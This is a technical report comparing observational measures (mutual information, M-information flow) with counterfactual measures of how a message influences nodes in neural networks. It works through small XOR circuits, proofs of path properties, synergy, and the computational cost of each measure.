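# Counterfactual and observational measures of a node's influence in a neural network

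## The network, the message and the three kinds of evidence

A neural network, biological or artificial, consists of many simple units, called nodes, that receive signals, compute something from them and pass the result on. Researchers who want to understand, repair or prune a network need to know how much a given node matters, and their measures fall into two broad families. Observational measures require only recordings of what each node did over many runs, which researchers check for statistical dependence. Counterfactual measures require more than recordings, because they concern what would have happened on one particular run if one variable had been different and everything independent of that variable had stayed the same. The two kinds of measure can give different results for the same node, and more recordings do not always resolve the difference.

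A record of a node's activations (the values it puts out) over thousands of inputs still leaves much open about its role. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranks neurons in language models in two ways. For the first ranking, the researchers run the model as usual, sort each neuron's recorded activations into eight bins, and compute how much knowing the bin reduces their uncertainty about whether the prompt was one of their "network" prompts or an ordinary one. For the second, they set the neuron to zero and measure how far the log-probability of the target answer falls. The two rankings need not agree, because the first is calculated without changing the model's computation.

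### Two questions about one node

The two rankings use different methods and answer different questions. The message is the variable that someone wants to trace, such as a label, a stimulus or a feature of the input. One question is whether the message influences the node, and the other is whether the node influences the output. People often confuse the two because they assume that a node that responds to the message must help carry it to the output.

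*Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) gives a small counterexample in each direction. In the first, a node tracks the message very closely, but all its outgoing weights are zero, so deleting it doesn't change the output.

In their other counterexample, a node acts as a gate. It sends a value W that is unrelated to the message M, which is either 0 or 1. The next node adds M and W and outputs the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. If W is 0 on half the trials and −2 on the other half, the output equals M when W is 0 and is zero when W is −2, whatever M is. If the node that sends W is deleted, the next node receives only M, and the output equals M on every trial. Deleting the node therefore changes how the output depends on M, even though the node carried no information about M.

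Something like the first counterexample also occurs in large models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that handle both text and images, using probes (small classifiers that learn to read a variable off a network's activations) and interventions at the same layers. In Chameleon-7B, the probe is informative, and altering the activations along a single direction produces a spatially selective effect of 33.2 percentage points. In the image-understanding path of BAGEL, the probe is also informative, but the same kind of intervention produces an effect of −7.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Removing a larger subspace there did not produce a selective effect either. The researchers interpret these results as showing that the information is present but entangled with the model's general capacity.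 *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) draws the general distinction between information that is observable from activations and information that the model causally uses.

### The computational system

We need a model of the network to make either question precise. The rest of this report uses the one from Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover's *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2020). They designed it with the brain in mind but kept it general enough for artificial networks.

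The network starts as a graph with an edge from every node to every node, including itself. Unrolling this graph in time makes a copy of every node for each time step 0, 1, 2 and so on, with each edge running from a node at one step to a node at the next. A node A becomes A0, A1, A2 and so on, and the edge from A1 to A2 represents what the node keeps in memory between those two steps. The unrolled graph has no loops, because every edge points forward in time, and a node can carry the message at one step and not at the next. Most edges in any actual example carry nothing, and diagrams leave them out.

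Each edge carries a random variable, its transmission. A node computes its outgoing transmissions from its incoming ones and from noise that it generates itself:

outgoing transmissions = f(incoming transmissions, own noise)

Here f is a deterministic function that may differ between nodes and between time steps. All the randomness inside the node comes from the noise term. The noise at each node is independent of the noise at every other node, of the message, and of everything transmitted earlier. The message M enters only at time 0. The input nodes are the nodes at time 0 whose transmissions depend statistically on M.

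An observer records every transmission on every edge, without measurement error, over many independent trials. The observer sees a node's noise only if the node transmits it. Venkatesh and colleagues concede that these assumptions are generous for neuroscience, because electrodes usually record nodes rather than edges, memories may be hard to observe, and neurons do not fire in step with a clock.

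A trained artificial network fits better, because its layers serve as the time steps and a program can log every activation exactly. Venkatesh and colleagues made two adjustments for such networks in their 2021 study. First, a neuron sends the same activation along all its outgoing edges, scaled by different weights, so one can speak of the information at a node rather than on an edge. Second, the nodes compute deterministically, so the transmissions are random variables only because the inputs come from a distribution or a dataset. The noise is then whatever in the input varies from example to example independently of the message. If the message is the colour of a handwritten digit, the noise is its shape and position, provided that these are independent of the colour in the data.

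This arrangement is an instance of a structural causal model, a standard object in the theory of causation. Such a model consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes its value from its direct causes and its own noise. No variable may be a direct or indirect cause of itself. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) gives a compact version for binary variables and defines an intervention as replacing a variable's function with a constant while leaving every other function unchanged. Structural causal models are usually drawn with variables as nodes, whereas in the computational system the nodes are units that compute and the edges carry the variables. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) writes an ordinary feedforward network as a deterministic structural causal model in which each layer is a function of the one before and the input is the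 only variable with a source outside the model.

### Mutual information

Observational measures need a way to express how much a recorded transmission reveals about the message, and the usual choice is mutual information. The entropy H(A) of a variable A is the uncertainty about its value, in bits. A fair bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between A and B is the average reduction in uncertainty about A that comes from learning B:

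I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

It is symmetric in A and B, never negative, and zero exactly when the two are independent. If A is a fair bit and B is a copy of it that comes out wrong 11% of the time, then I(A;B) is about 0.5 bits. (The binned ranking of neurons described earlier computes exactly this quantity, between the type of prompt and the bin.)

Conditional mutual information, I(A;B|C), is the same reduction for someone who already knows C, averaged over the values of C. It can be smaller than I(A;B), and it is zero if B adds no information about A beyond what C provides. It can also be larger. For example, a stairwell lamp may have a switch at each end of the stairs, where flipping either switch changes the lamp. If both switches are in random positions, seeing the lamp gives no information about the upstairs switch, so I(upstairs; lamp) = 0. Someone who knows the position of the downstairs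 switch can work out the position of the upstairs switch from the lamp, so I(upstairs; lamp | downstairs) = 1 bit.

The lamp computes the exclusive or, written XOR. For two bits A and B, A XOR B is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same.

### Three kinds of evidence about one trial

A node receives a fair bit M and sends X = M XOR F, where F is noise. F is 1 on 11% of trials, and on those trials the node flips the bit. On one trial, M was 1 and the node sent 0. We can ask three different questions about this case.

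The observational question is how often M was 1 in the recorded trials where the node sent 0. The answer is 11%, which anyone with enough recordings of M and X can calculate.

The interventional question is how often the node will send 0 if someone sets M to 0 and runs the circuit afresh. It will do so 89% of the time.

The counterfactual question is what the node would have sent in this same trial if M had been 0. Since M was 1 and the node sent 0, the noise F must have been 1. Keeping F at 1 and changing M to 0 gives 0 XOR 1 = 1, so the node would certainly have sent 1. In a fresh run, where F is not held at 1, setting M to 0 would most likely produce a 0.

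That last answer depends on knowing how the node works. Suppose another node has two independent noise bits, each equal to 1 on 11% of trials. One determines whether a message of 0 is flipped, and the other whether a message of 1 is flipped. Every recording and every experiment that sets M would give the same frequencies as before, so none of them could distinguish the two nodes. But from the error on this trial, we could now infer only the noise bit for a message of 1. If M had been 0, the other noise bit would have applied, and this node would have sent 0 with a probability of 89%, whereas the original node would have sent 1.

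In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) call these levels seeing, doing and imagining, following the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each level requires more information than the last. According to Pearl's note *3 layer causal hierarchy*, randomized trials can supply interventional quantities, but a counterfactual requires the functions of a structural model, or at least some of their properties. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, in *How else can we define Information Flow in Neural Circuits?*, classify measures in the same way. A measure is observational if it depends only on the joint distribution of the message and the transmissions. Interventional and counterfactual measures require information that this distribution doesn't contain, about what happens when someone changes a variable or holds it fixed.

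Holding the noise fixed makes sense only if changing M does not change the noise. Statistical independence does not guarantee this. The stairwell lamp is independent of the upstairs switch, but flipping the switch always changes the lamp. So Venkatesh and colleagues add the stricter condition that M must not be a cause of any node's noise.

In the computational system, observing a value of M and setting M to that value give the same distribution of transmissions, because every transmission is a function of M and noise that is independent of M. In the example above, the node sends 0 in 89% of trials, whether M happened to be 0 or someone set it to 0. Observation can't replace intervention in this way when measuring the node's influence on the output. The node with zero outgoing weights may well predict the output, because both respond to the same input, but setting its activation from outside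 would not change the output.

Each kind of evidence can therefore bear on either of the two questions:

| | Does the message influence the node? | Does the node influence the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Do the node's recorded activations predict the message? | Do they predict the output? |
| Interventional | Does setting the message change how often each activation occurs? | Does setting the activation change how often each output occurs? |
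| Counterfactual | On this trial, would another message have changed the activation? | On this trial, would another activation have changed the output? |

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, work through the right-hand column for a language model that refuses harmful requests. If activations at a layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer. If replacing those activations changes the rate of refusal, they have an effect under the tested conditions. The counterfactual question is whether a particular change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it actually complied with.

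Joshi and colleagues also annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models and found that readers could take roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence supports. The figure depends on how the annotators assigned verbs such as "encodes" to the three levels, so it is better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results.

### The relay circuit

A four-node circuit from Venkatesh and colleagues is enough to show most of the disagreements between measures. At time 0, node B0 receives the message M, a fair bit, and draws a second fair bit, Z, from its own noise. It sends M XOR Z to node A1 and Z to node C1. At time 1, A1 and C1 each pass their bit unchanged to node B2. At time 2, B2 takes the XOR of the two bits, which cancels Z and leaves M.

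There are four equally likely trials:

| M | Z | Bit through A1 (M XOR Z) | Bit through C1 (Z) | B2 computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Cryptographers use the same trick as this circuit to keep a message from an eavesdropper, and similar mixing occurs in efficient communication networks, so the circuit is less contrived than it may look.

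M enters at B0 and leaves at B2, and every path between them goes through A1 or C1. B0 uses M to compute the bit it sends through A1, but that bit is a fair coin flip whatever M is, and so is the bit that goes through C1. B2 cannot recover M from either bit alone. If the route through C1 is cut, so that B2 receives a constant 0 from it, B2 outputs M XOR Z. If the route through A1 is cut instead, B2 outputs Z. Both outputs are independent of M.

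## Measures from recorded activations, and the demand for an unbroken path

The obvious way to trace a message M through recordings is to mark every edge whose signal has mutual information with M. In the relay circuit, this test marks nothing between B0 and B2, because M XOR Z and Z are each independent of M. It marks whatever B2 sends next, because B2 has recovered M. On the resulting map, the message enters at B0, is absent for two time steps, and then leaves B2.

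Venkatesh and colleagues treat such a gap as a defect in the measure. Their Broken Telephone property requires that if a measure marks no edge at some time step, it marks no edge at any later step. The edges include those that represent memory, so if no edge carries information about M at some step, nothing later in the network can restore it.

This demand is easy to meet on its own. Venkatesh and colleagues point out that a measure can meet it by marking every edge or by marking none. The demand is useful for ruling out candidates among measures that already have other merits.

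### Three measures that lose the message

Testing whether I(M; edge) is positive for each edge alone fails on the relay circuit. But someone who knows Z can recover M from M XOR Z, so a natural repair is to mark an edge if it is informative about M either alone or given one other edge at the same time step. This works on the relay circuit, where I(M; M XOR Z | Z) and I(M; Z | M XOR Z) are both 1 bit.

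The measure fails if the circuit uses two noise bits. Suppose that three edges carry M XOR Z1 XOR Z2, Z1 and Z2 to the final node, which takes their XOR and recovers M. Any three of the four bits M, Z1, Z2 and M XOR Z1 XOR Z2 are independent coin flips, so knowing one edge never makes another informative about M. The measure therefore marks none of the three edges, even though M reappears one step later. If the measure allowed for knowing two other edges, it would handle this circuit but fail on one with three noise bits.

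We could instead condition on all the other edges. This handles any number of noise bits, but it fails when the circuit sends the same value along two edges. In the example from Venkatesh and colleagues, two edges carry M XOR Z to the final node. Two more edges carry Z, one to the final node and one into the memory of the node that sends it. Each edge duplicates another, so it adds no information about M once all the other edges are known. No edge is informative about M on its own either. The measure therefore marks no edges, although the final node recovers M as before.

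### Conditioning on some subset

Venkatesh and colleagues settled on a definition that they call M-information flow. An edge E has M-information flow if there is some subset S of the other edges at the same time step, possibly empty, for which

I(M; X(E) | X(S)) > 0

Here X(E) is the transmission on E and X(S) is the set of transmissions on S. In the circuit with duplicates, we can choose an S that contains one of the edges carrying Z and leaves out the twin of the edge we are testing. The following table lists what each measure marks in the three circuits, at the step before the final node recovers M:

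| Transmissions at that step | Edge alone | Alone or given one other | Alone or given all others | Given some subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M XOR Z, Z | none | both | both | both |
| M XOR Z1 XOR Z2, Z1, Z2 | none | none | all | all |
| M XOR Z twice, Z twice | none | all | none | all |

The reason lies in the chain rule for mutual information. The information that several transmissions jointly carry about M is the sum of what each one adds to those before it:

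I(M; X1, X2, X3, ...) = I(M; X1) + I(M; X2 | X1) + I(M; X3 | X1, X2) + ...

The total is 1 bit in all three circuits. For the relay circuit, the terms are 0 + 1. For two noise bits they are 0 + 0 + 1, and for the circuit with duplicates, listing both copies of M XOR Z first, 0 + 0 + 1 + 0. A measure based on only single edges, only pairs, or only complete sets can miss the one nonzero term. M-information flow can't miss it, because every term in the sum is the information in one edge given some subset of the others.

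### Why the message cannot vanish and reappear

The proof that M-information flow has the Broken Telephone property takes three steps.

1. Suppose that no edge at time t has M-information flow. Then every term in the chain rule is zero, whatever order we list the edges in. The transmissions at time t, taken all together, are therefore independent of M.

2. Everything that the nodes send at time t+1 is a function of the transmissions at time t and of new noise W. The data processing inequality is the rule that computing a function of some variables cannot add information about M. So

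   I(M; transmissions at t+1) ≤ I(M; transmissions at t) + I(M; W | transmissions at t) = 0 + 0

   The last term is zero because the new noise is independent of M and of everything sent earlier.

3. Take any edge at time t+1 and any subset S of the other edges there. Write out the chain rule with S first, then the edge, then whatever remains. The terms add up to zero and none of them can be negative, so the edge adds nothing about M given S. Since the edge and the subset were arbitrary, no edge at time t+1 has M-information flow, and the same argument applies at every later step.

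### Why there is an unbroken path

The Broken Telephone property guarantees that at each step until the message is gone, at least one edge has M-information flow, but these edges need not form a connected path. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore proved the stronger result that if the transmissions leaving a node depend on M, then at least one path from an input node to that node has M-information flow on every edge.

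Venkatesh and colleagues prove this by assuming that no such path exists and showing that the output node must then be independent of M. Tracing a path backwards from the output along edges with M-information flow doesn't work, because a node can have M-information flow on an outgoing edge and none on any incoming edge.

We call a node reachable if it is an input node or if there is a path to it from an input node along which every edge has M-information flow. By assumption, the output node is unreachable. No edge from a reachable node to an unreachable one has M-information flow, because otherwise the second node would be reachable.

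We can go through the unreachable nodes in order of time, starting with the earliest. If these are at time 0, they are not input nodes, so what they send depends only on their own noise. If they are later, all their incoming edges come from reachable nodes and have no M-information flow. By the chain rule, those edges are independent of M even when taken together. In either case, what the earliest unreachable nodes send is independent of M.

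At the next step, unreachable nodes may receive transmissions from both sides. The transmissions from earlier unreachable nodes are jointly independent of M, as we have just seen. The transmissions from reachable nodes lack M-information flow, so they add nothing about M given any other transmissions at that step, including those from unreachable nodes. The noise adds nothing either:

I(M; from unreachable nodes, from reachable nodes, noise) = 0 + 0 + 0

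So these nodes also send nothing that depends on M. Repeating the argument step by step eventually shows the same for the output node, which contradicts the assumption that its transmissions depend on M.

The second zero in that sum requires arbitrary subsets. If "unmarked" meant only that an edge is uninformative on its own, the reachable nodes could send M XOR Z along an unmarked edge while an unreachable node sent Z, and the node receiving both could recover M.

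The theorem also requires a recording of every edge. If the route through C1 in the relay circuit isn't recorded, the only recorded transmission at that step is M XOR Z, which is independent of M, so the gap returns. Missing nodes can sometimes be detected from the recordings. In a fully recorded system, the transmissions at one step can't contain information about M beyond what the previous step's transmissions contained, so if they do, some node wasn't recorded. But passing this check doesn't prove that the recording is complete. Venkatesh and colleagues give an example in which a hidden node sends the same bit as a recorded one, and the next node uses only the hidden copy. The recording passes the check because the recorded copy is enough to account for the output, even though cutting the hidden edge would change the output.

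### Synergy

M XOR Z and Z are an example of synergy, which is information that several variables carry together and none of them carries alone. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, compare it to sending an encrypted letter along with a second letter that explains how to decrypt it. Writing the same plain message in both letters would be redundancy. Mutual information alone doesn't cleanly separate the two effects, and partial information decomposition is an attempt to do so. For two variables A and B, it splits the information about M into four parts:

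I(M; A, B) = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic

I(M; A) = unique to A + redundant

I(M; A | B) = unique to A + synergistic

The last line follows from the other two if B replaces A in the second. Once B is known, A's contribution loses whatever A and B share and gains whatever can be learned only from the two together. For M XOR Z and Z, the first three parts are zero and the synergistic part is 1 bit.

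This is why fixing the size of the conditioning set in advance is not enough. A set that is too small may lack some of the partners an edge needs for its synergy, while one that is too large may contain a redundant copy of the edge, which leaves the edge with nothing to add.

There is no agreed formula for these parts. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches since 2010, and some of the properties that researchers want from such a formula are incompatible. M-information flow doesn't depend on the choice. Venkatesh and colleagues showed that, for any formula that satisfies the equations above and keeps all four parts non-negative, an edge has M-information flow exactly when it is informative about M on its own or has positive synergy with some subset of the other edges. Some of the formulas that Liardi and colleagues review allow negative parts, so the result does not cover them.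 The number of parts grows quickly with the number of variables, from 4 for two variables to 18 for three and 166 for four, but M-information flow needs only the two-variable version because it treats the whole subset S as a single variable.

### From marks to amounts

M-information flow as defined so far is either present or absent. To rank edges, we need an amount, and Venkatesh and colleagues suggest the largest value that the conditional mutual information reaches over all subsets:

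flow(E) = maximum over S of I(M; X(E) | X(S))

This quantity is zero exactly when the edge has no M-information flow. They offer it as a natural extension rather than something derived from first principles, and it isn't conserved. In the relay circuit, the two edges into B2 get 1 bit each, for a total of 2 bits, even though the message is only 1 bit. Flow can also end at a node that doesn't pass anything on.

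One of their examples shows what such an amount can add. Alice sends a number M to Bob over a noisy channel, and Bob sends his estimate back over a noiseless one. After that, Alice sends only the error in Bob's latest estimate, and Bob uses it to improve the estimate, which gradually approaches M. Neuroscientists often study such exchanges with Granger causality, which measures how much one signal's past helps to predict another signal beyond what that other signal's own past provides. Although the message travels from Alice to Bob, Granger causality is infinite from Bob to Alice, because Bob's estimates determine exactly what Alice sends next, and finite from Alice to Bob, because of the noise.

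Granger causality makes no reference to the message M, so it can't distinguish M from other influences. The maximum over subsets gives a more sensible picture. Alice's corrections are pure noise and, taken alone, are independent of M, but adding a correction to Bob's estimate gives M. Her flow starts close to the full entropy of M and shrinks as Bob's estimate improves, while Bob's flow starts small and grows towards that value.

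For artificial networks, Venkatesh and colleagues moved the definition from edges to nodes in their 2021 study. A node's flow is the largest value of I(M; activation | S) over all subsets S of the other nodes in its layer. To get a number for each outgoing edge, they multiply the node's flow by the absolute value of the edge's weight. They call this last step a heuristic, based on the idea that an edge with a larger weight has more influence on the node it leads to.

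### The cost of checking every subset

A node in a layer of n nodes has n − 1 neighbours, and therefore 2^(n−1) subsets of neighbours to condition on. For n = 20, there are 524,288 subsets for each node, or more than ten million for the layer. The networks in the 2021 study had hidden layers of three or six nodes, so each node had at most 32 subsets.

The problem is worse for edges in a fully connected system, because N nodes have N² edges at each time step, including those that represent memory. Venkatesh and colleagues put the practical limit at about five or six nodes if nothing is known about the wiring. Knowing the anatomy can greatly reduce the number of edges to consider. For example, a standard description of the brain's reward network has 11 nodes and only 17 edges, compared with 121 if every node were connected to every other and to itself.

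The search can start with the edge alone, then go through single partners, pairs, triples and so on, and stop at the first positive test. Stopping early saves time only for edges that have M-information flow, because we have to try every subset to conclude that an edge has none. Finding the maximum also requires trying every subset. Once we know that an edge has no M-information flow, we can leave it out of every other edge's subsets, because Venkatesh and colleagues proved that conditioning on such edges makes no difference.

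So many tests also produce false alarms. If each test wrongly finds a dependence 5% of the time, then 524,288 tests on a node with no M-information flow will produce about 26,000 positive results on average, and a single one is enough to mark the node. The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of tests, but then each test requires such strong evidence that it may miss real dependence, especially weak synergy. Even a single conditional mutual information is difficult to estimate from data, particularly when S contains many continuous activations.

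I expect these time and data requirements to matter more in practice than any of the odd circuits below. The path theorem applies to a search over all subsets with enough data to get every test right. Anyone who searches only pairs to save time is again using a measure that two noise bits can defeat.

### Orphans

Even with perfect data, M-information flow can mark edges that seem to have nothing to do with the message. Suppose the relay circuit had separate nodes to receive M and draw Z, instead of B0 doing both. At time 0, A0 holds M and passes it to A1, while C0 draws Z and sends it to both A1 and C1. At time 1, A1 computes M XOR Z and sends it to B2, and C1 sends Z to B2. As before, B2 recovers M.

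At time 0, the edge from C0 to C1 carries Z and has no M-information flow. The other edges carry M and another copy of Z, and conditioning on these does not make Z informative about M. At time 1, C1 sends the same bit Z, but it now has M-information flow because another edge carries M XOR Z, and I(M; Z | M XOR Z) is 1 bit. C1 therefore has outgoing M-information flow but no incoming M-information flow, and Venkatesh and colleagues call such a node an orphan.

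C1 only copies its input, so it hasn't created any information. Another node's transmission changed between the two steps. M-information flow on an edge depends on all the transmissions at that time step, so the same bit can gain or lose this flow without changing.

Orphans also appear in the butterfly network, a standard example from the theory of efficient communication. Two senders have one bit each, M1 and M2, and two receivers each need both bits. Each receiver gets one bit along its own side route and works out the other using M1 XOR M2, which arrives over a shared middle link. The side route that carries only M1 has no flow of information about M2 at first, but it gains such flow once the middle link carries the XOR, because M1 and the XOR together determine M2.

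### Pruning back from the output

Venkatesh and colleagues use the path theorem to remove orphans with an ordinary depth-first search. The search starts at the output node, follows edges with M-information flow backwards in time, and keeps only those on a trail that reaches an input node. The theorem guarantees that at least one such trail exists. The search's running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes and edges, so almost all the computation goes into finding the edges with M-information flow.

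In the circuit where C0 draws Z, the search goes back from B2 to A1 and C1. C1 has no incoming edge with M-information flow, so the search discards the edge carrying Z. It keeps the path through A1, which continues back to A0. In the butterfly network, tracing M2 to the receiver whose side route carries M1 leaves only the path through the middle link, which is the only way M2 reaches that receiver.

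But pruning removes nothing in the original relay circuit. B0 sends M XOR Z and Z at the same time, so both edges have M-information flow from the start, and both routes lead back to an input node. The edges carrying Z stay on the map, although the circuit does not compute Z from M.

Pruning can also remove the wrong edge. In *How else can we define Information Flow in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh and colleagues describe a circuit in which A0 sends M to A1 and B1, and B0 draws Z and sends it to the same two nodes. A1 computes M XOR Z and passes it through A2. B1 sends the pair [M, Z] to B2, which passes on only Z. The final node, B3, receives M XOR Z from A2 and Z from B2, and recovers M.

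| Time step | Edge on the A route | Edge on the B route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M XOR Z: no M-information flow | [M, Z]: M-information flow |
| 2 | M XOR Z: M-information flow | Z: M-information flow |

At time 1, M XOR Z is uninformative alone. The only useful variable to condition on is the pair [M, Z], which already contains M, so M XOR Z adds nothing. At time 2, M is no longer available by itself, and both edges have M-information flow. Searching back from B3, we discard the edge from A2 because A2 is an orphan. We keep the edge from B2 because its path leads back through B1 to A0.

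The surviving path therefore ends with an edge that carries pure noise, and the search discards M XOR Z, the only transmission at time 2 that would have been different if M had been different. The path is unbroken, as the theorem guarantees, but most people would draw a different one.

Venkatesh and colleagues consider this circuit very unlikely to occur in practice. This seems right if each node is a single neuron that sends one number. It is less clear when a node stands for a group of neurons or a brain region, because each edge then carries many values, and it would be ordinary for one edge to carry the message along with other things.

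### Conditioning on functions of transmissions

The trouble in the last circuit is that conditioning on an edge means conditioning on everything it carries. We would like to use the Z in [M, Z] without also using the M. Venkatesh and colleagues propose a modified definition that allows this. An edge E has modified M-information flow if there are other edges E1, ..., Ek at the same time step, and functions h1, ..., hk, for which

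I(M; X(E) | h1(X(E1)), ..., hk(X(Ek))) > 0

At time 1 in the last circuit, let h be the function that takes the pair [M, Z] and returns only Z. Given Z, the transmission M XOR Z determines M, so the edge from A1 to A2 now has modified flow. A2 is no longer an orphan, and pruning keeps the route through A1 and A2 that it previously discarded.

If every function returns its input, the modified definition is the same as the original. It therefore marks every edge that the original marks, so it still guarantees an unbroken path, but it also keeps the edges that the original marked without good cause. In the circuit where C0 draws Z, C1 is still an orphan. In the circuit with the pair, the edge carrying Z from B2 to B3 is still marked.

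The definition does not include a procedure for computing it. The original requires a search over a finite number of subsets. The modified version also requires a search over functions, and Venkatesh and colleagues note that the output of these functions can have arbitrarily many dimensions. If a transmission takes only finitely many values, the search is still finite, because two functions are equivalent when they group the same values together. A transmission with four values, such as [M, Z], allows 15 groupings, and one with ten values allows 115,975. The search must also cover every combination of groupings across the edges in the subset. Continuous activations allow infinitely many groupings, so anyone using the definition would have to restrict the functions to a manageable family, and would lose the benefit of the modification whenever the right function lay outside that family.

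The extra freedom also makes the modified definition mark edges that the original does not. Suppose that one edge carries the pair [M, Z], another carries Z, and no node ever combines M with Z. The edge carrying Z has no M-information flow under the original definition, but it does under the modified one, because M XOR Z is a function of the pair, and Z reveals M to someone who knows M XOR Z.

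## Counterfactual influence: change the message, hold the noise fixed

M XOR Z and Z look alike to an observer of the relay circuit, because each is a fair coin flip that reveals M only to someone who knows the other. But B0 uses M to compute M XOR Z, whereas it would have sent the same Z whatever M had been.

Venkatesh and colleagues left this difference aside in their first paper, where they described counterfactual measures as "a purely theoretical notion". In their follow-up, they based a definition of information flow on the difference and called it counterfactual causal influence.

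### The definition

A node computes each transmission from its incoming transmissions and its own noise. Those incoming transmissions are themselves functions of earlier transmissions and earlier noise. If we keep substituting backwards until time 0, only the message and the noise remain:

X = g(M, W)

Here X is the transmission on one edge, and W is all the noise that any node has generated up to that time. M has counterfactual influence on the edge if there are two values of the message, m and m', and some possible value w of the noise, for which

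g(m, w) ≠ g(m', w)

In the relay circuit, the only noise is Z. On the route through A1, g(m, z) = m XOR z. With Z held at 0, changing M from 0 to 1 changes the bit from 0 to 1, so M influences this edge. On the route through C1, g(m, z) = z, so changing M does nothing whether Z is 0 or 1, and M has no influence there.

The definition also gives the intuitive answer in the circuits that were problematic for M-information flow. If a separate node C0 draws Z, M influences nothing that C0 or C1 sends, so C1 is no longer an orphan. In the circuit with the pair [M, Z], M influences M XOR Z at both time steps but not the Z that B2 passes on at the end. Pruning, by contrast, kept that Z and discarded M XOR Z.

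This condition is weak because it only has to hold for one value of the noise. Suppose a node sends M AND Z, which equals M when Z is 1 and is 0 otherwise. M influences the edge even if Z is 1 on only one trial in a million.

The definition doesn't involve any other edge, so there are no subsets to search. With a binary message and k noise bits, we could check a whole circuit by running it twice for each of the 2^k settings of the noise, once with M = 0 and once with M = 1. Each pair of runs checks every edge at once. But we would need to control the noise or know the functions that the nodes compute, and recordings don't let us do either.

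### Why there are no orphans

Venkatesh and colleagues prove in four steps that if M influences an edge leaving a node after time 0, it also influences at least one edge entering that node.

1. M influences a set of edges, treated as one joint transmission, exactly when it influences at least one edge in the set. The joint transmission is just a list of the individual ones. If one entry changes, the list changes, and if no entry changes, the list can't change either.

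2. Suppose that M influences none of the edges entering a node. By step 1, changing M with the noise fixed leaves the whole list of incoming transmissions as it was.

3. The node's own noise also stays the same, because M is not a cause of it.

4. The node's outgoing transmissions are a function of its incoming transmissions and its own noise. Neither has changed, so the outgoing transmissions haven't changed either, and M influences none of them.

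So a node with no influenced incoming edge has no influenced outgoing edge, which is the same as saying that there are no orphans.

### Why there is an unbroken path

The path property starts from the fact that the transmissions leaving the output node depend statistically on M. To use the result above, we first need to show that this dependence implies influence.

If M does not influence a transmission X, then g(m, w) is the same for every m, so X is a function of W alone. Since W is independent of M, so is X, and I(M; X) = 0. Therefore, if a transmission depends statistically on M, M must influence it.

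The path now follows by walking backwards:

1. The transmissions leaving the output node jointly depend on M, so M influences them jointly. By the first step of the previous proof, M influences at least one of them.

2. There are no orphans, so M influences some edge entering the output node.

3. That edge comes from a node one time step earlier. M influences an edge leaving this node, so it also influences an edge entering it, and so on back to time 0.

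4. The node we reach at time 0 must be an input node, because the model lets the other nodes at time 0 compute only from their own noise.

The proof for M-information flow had to work forwards because a backward walk could end at an orphan. With counterfactual influence, any backward walk along influenced edges reaches the input.

The last step relies on how the model treats time 0. An input node is one whose transmissions, taken together, depend statistically on M. B0 is an input node because its two bits jointly determine M. The model excludes any node that receives M at time 0 but sends only M XOR Z, where Z is a fair random bit, because that transmission is independent of M.

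### The step that fails for mutual information

We could try the same proof with a simpler measure that marks an edge if that edge alone is informative about M. Much of the proof still works. If a node's incoming transmissions are jointly independent of M, then its outgoing transmissions are also independent of M, by the data processing inequality.

The first step, the one about sets, fails. M XOR Z and Z are jointly informative about M, although neither is informative alone. B2 therefore has a marked outgoing edge but no marked incoming edge, so a backward walk from the output stops immediately. Venkatesh and colleagues remark that the step about sets may seem trivial for counterfactual influence, but it is crucial to the path proof.

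M-information flow fixes this step by conditioning on other edges, but whether an edge has flow then depends on what those other edges carry, which is how C1 became an orphan. Counterfactual influence depends only on the edge's own function g, so copying a transmission onto another edge can't change whether M influences the original.

### Two ways to measure the amount

To rank edges, we need to know how much M influences each one. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) gives two measures of influence for models that make decisions about people, such as whom to hire. In that setting, the message is a protected attribute such as gender, the transmission is the model's decision, and the noise is everything else that affects the decision but is neither a cause nor an effect of the attribute.

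The first measure is the expected change in the transmission when someone redraws the message and keeps the noise:

expected change = E |g(M, W) − g(M', W)|

M' is an independent draw from the distribution of M, and W is the same in both terms. If M is a fair bit, M' differs from M half the time. M XOR Z flips whenever they differ, so its expected change is 0.5.

This quantity depends on the units of the transmission. If a node multiplies its output by ten, the expected change is ten times as large, even though the next node could undo the scaling with a weight a tenth of the size. The quantity also makes little sense for a transmission that is a category rather than a number.

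The second measure is the mutual information between the message and the transmission for someone who knows the noise, I(M; X | W). Rescaling X does not affect it. Dutta and colleagues prove that it is zero in exactly the same cases as the expected change. For variables with finitely many values, we can expand it as

I(M; X | W) = H(X | W) − H(X | M, W) = H(X | W)

The term H(X | M, W) is zero because M and W together determine X. The remaining term is zero exactly when X is the same for every possible M at each noise value that can occur. The expected change is a weighted sum of the differences |g(m, w) − g(m', w)|, none of which is negative, so it is zero under the same condition.

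Sani, Mastakouri and Janzing (2023), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation Through the Causal Marginal Problem*, interpret I(M; X | W) as the strength of the influence on single cases, in each of which the noise is fixed. For a binary message and a binary transmission, they show that

I(M; X | W) = H(M) × (probability that flipping M would flip X)

Fixing the noise leaves only four possible functions from M to X. X can be always 0, always 1, a copy of M, or the opposite of M. X carries no information about M in the first two cases and complete information in the other two.

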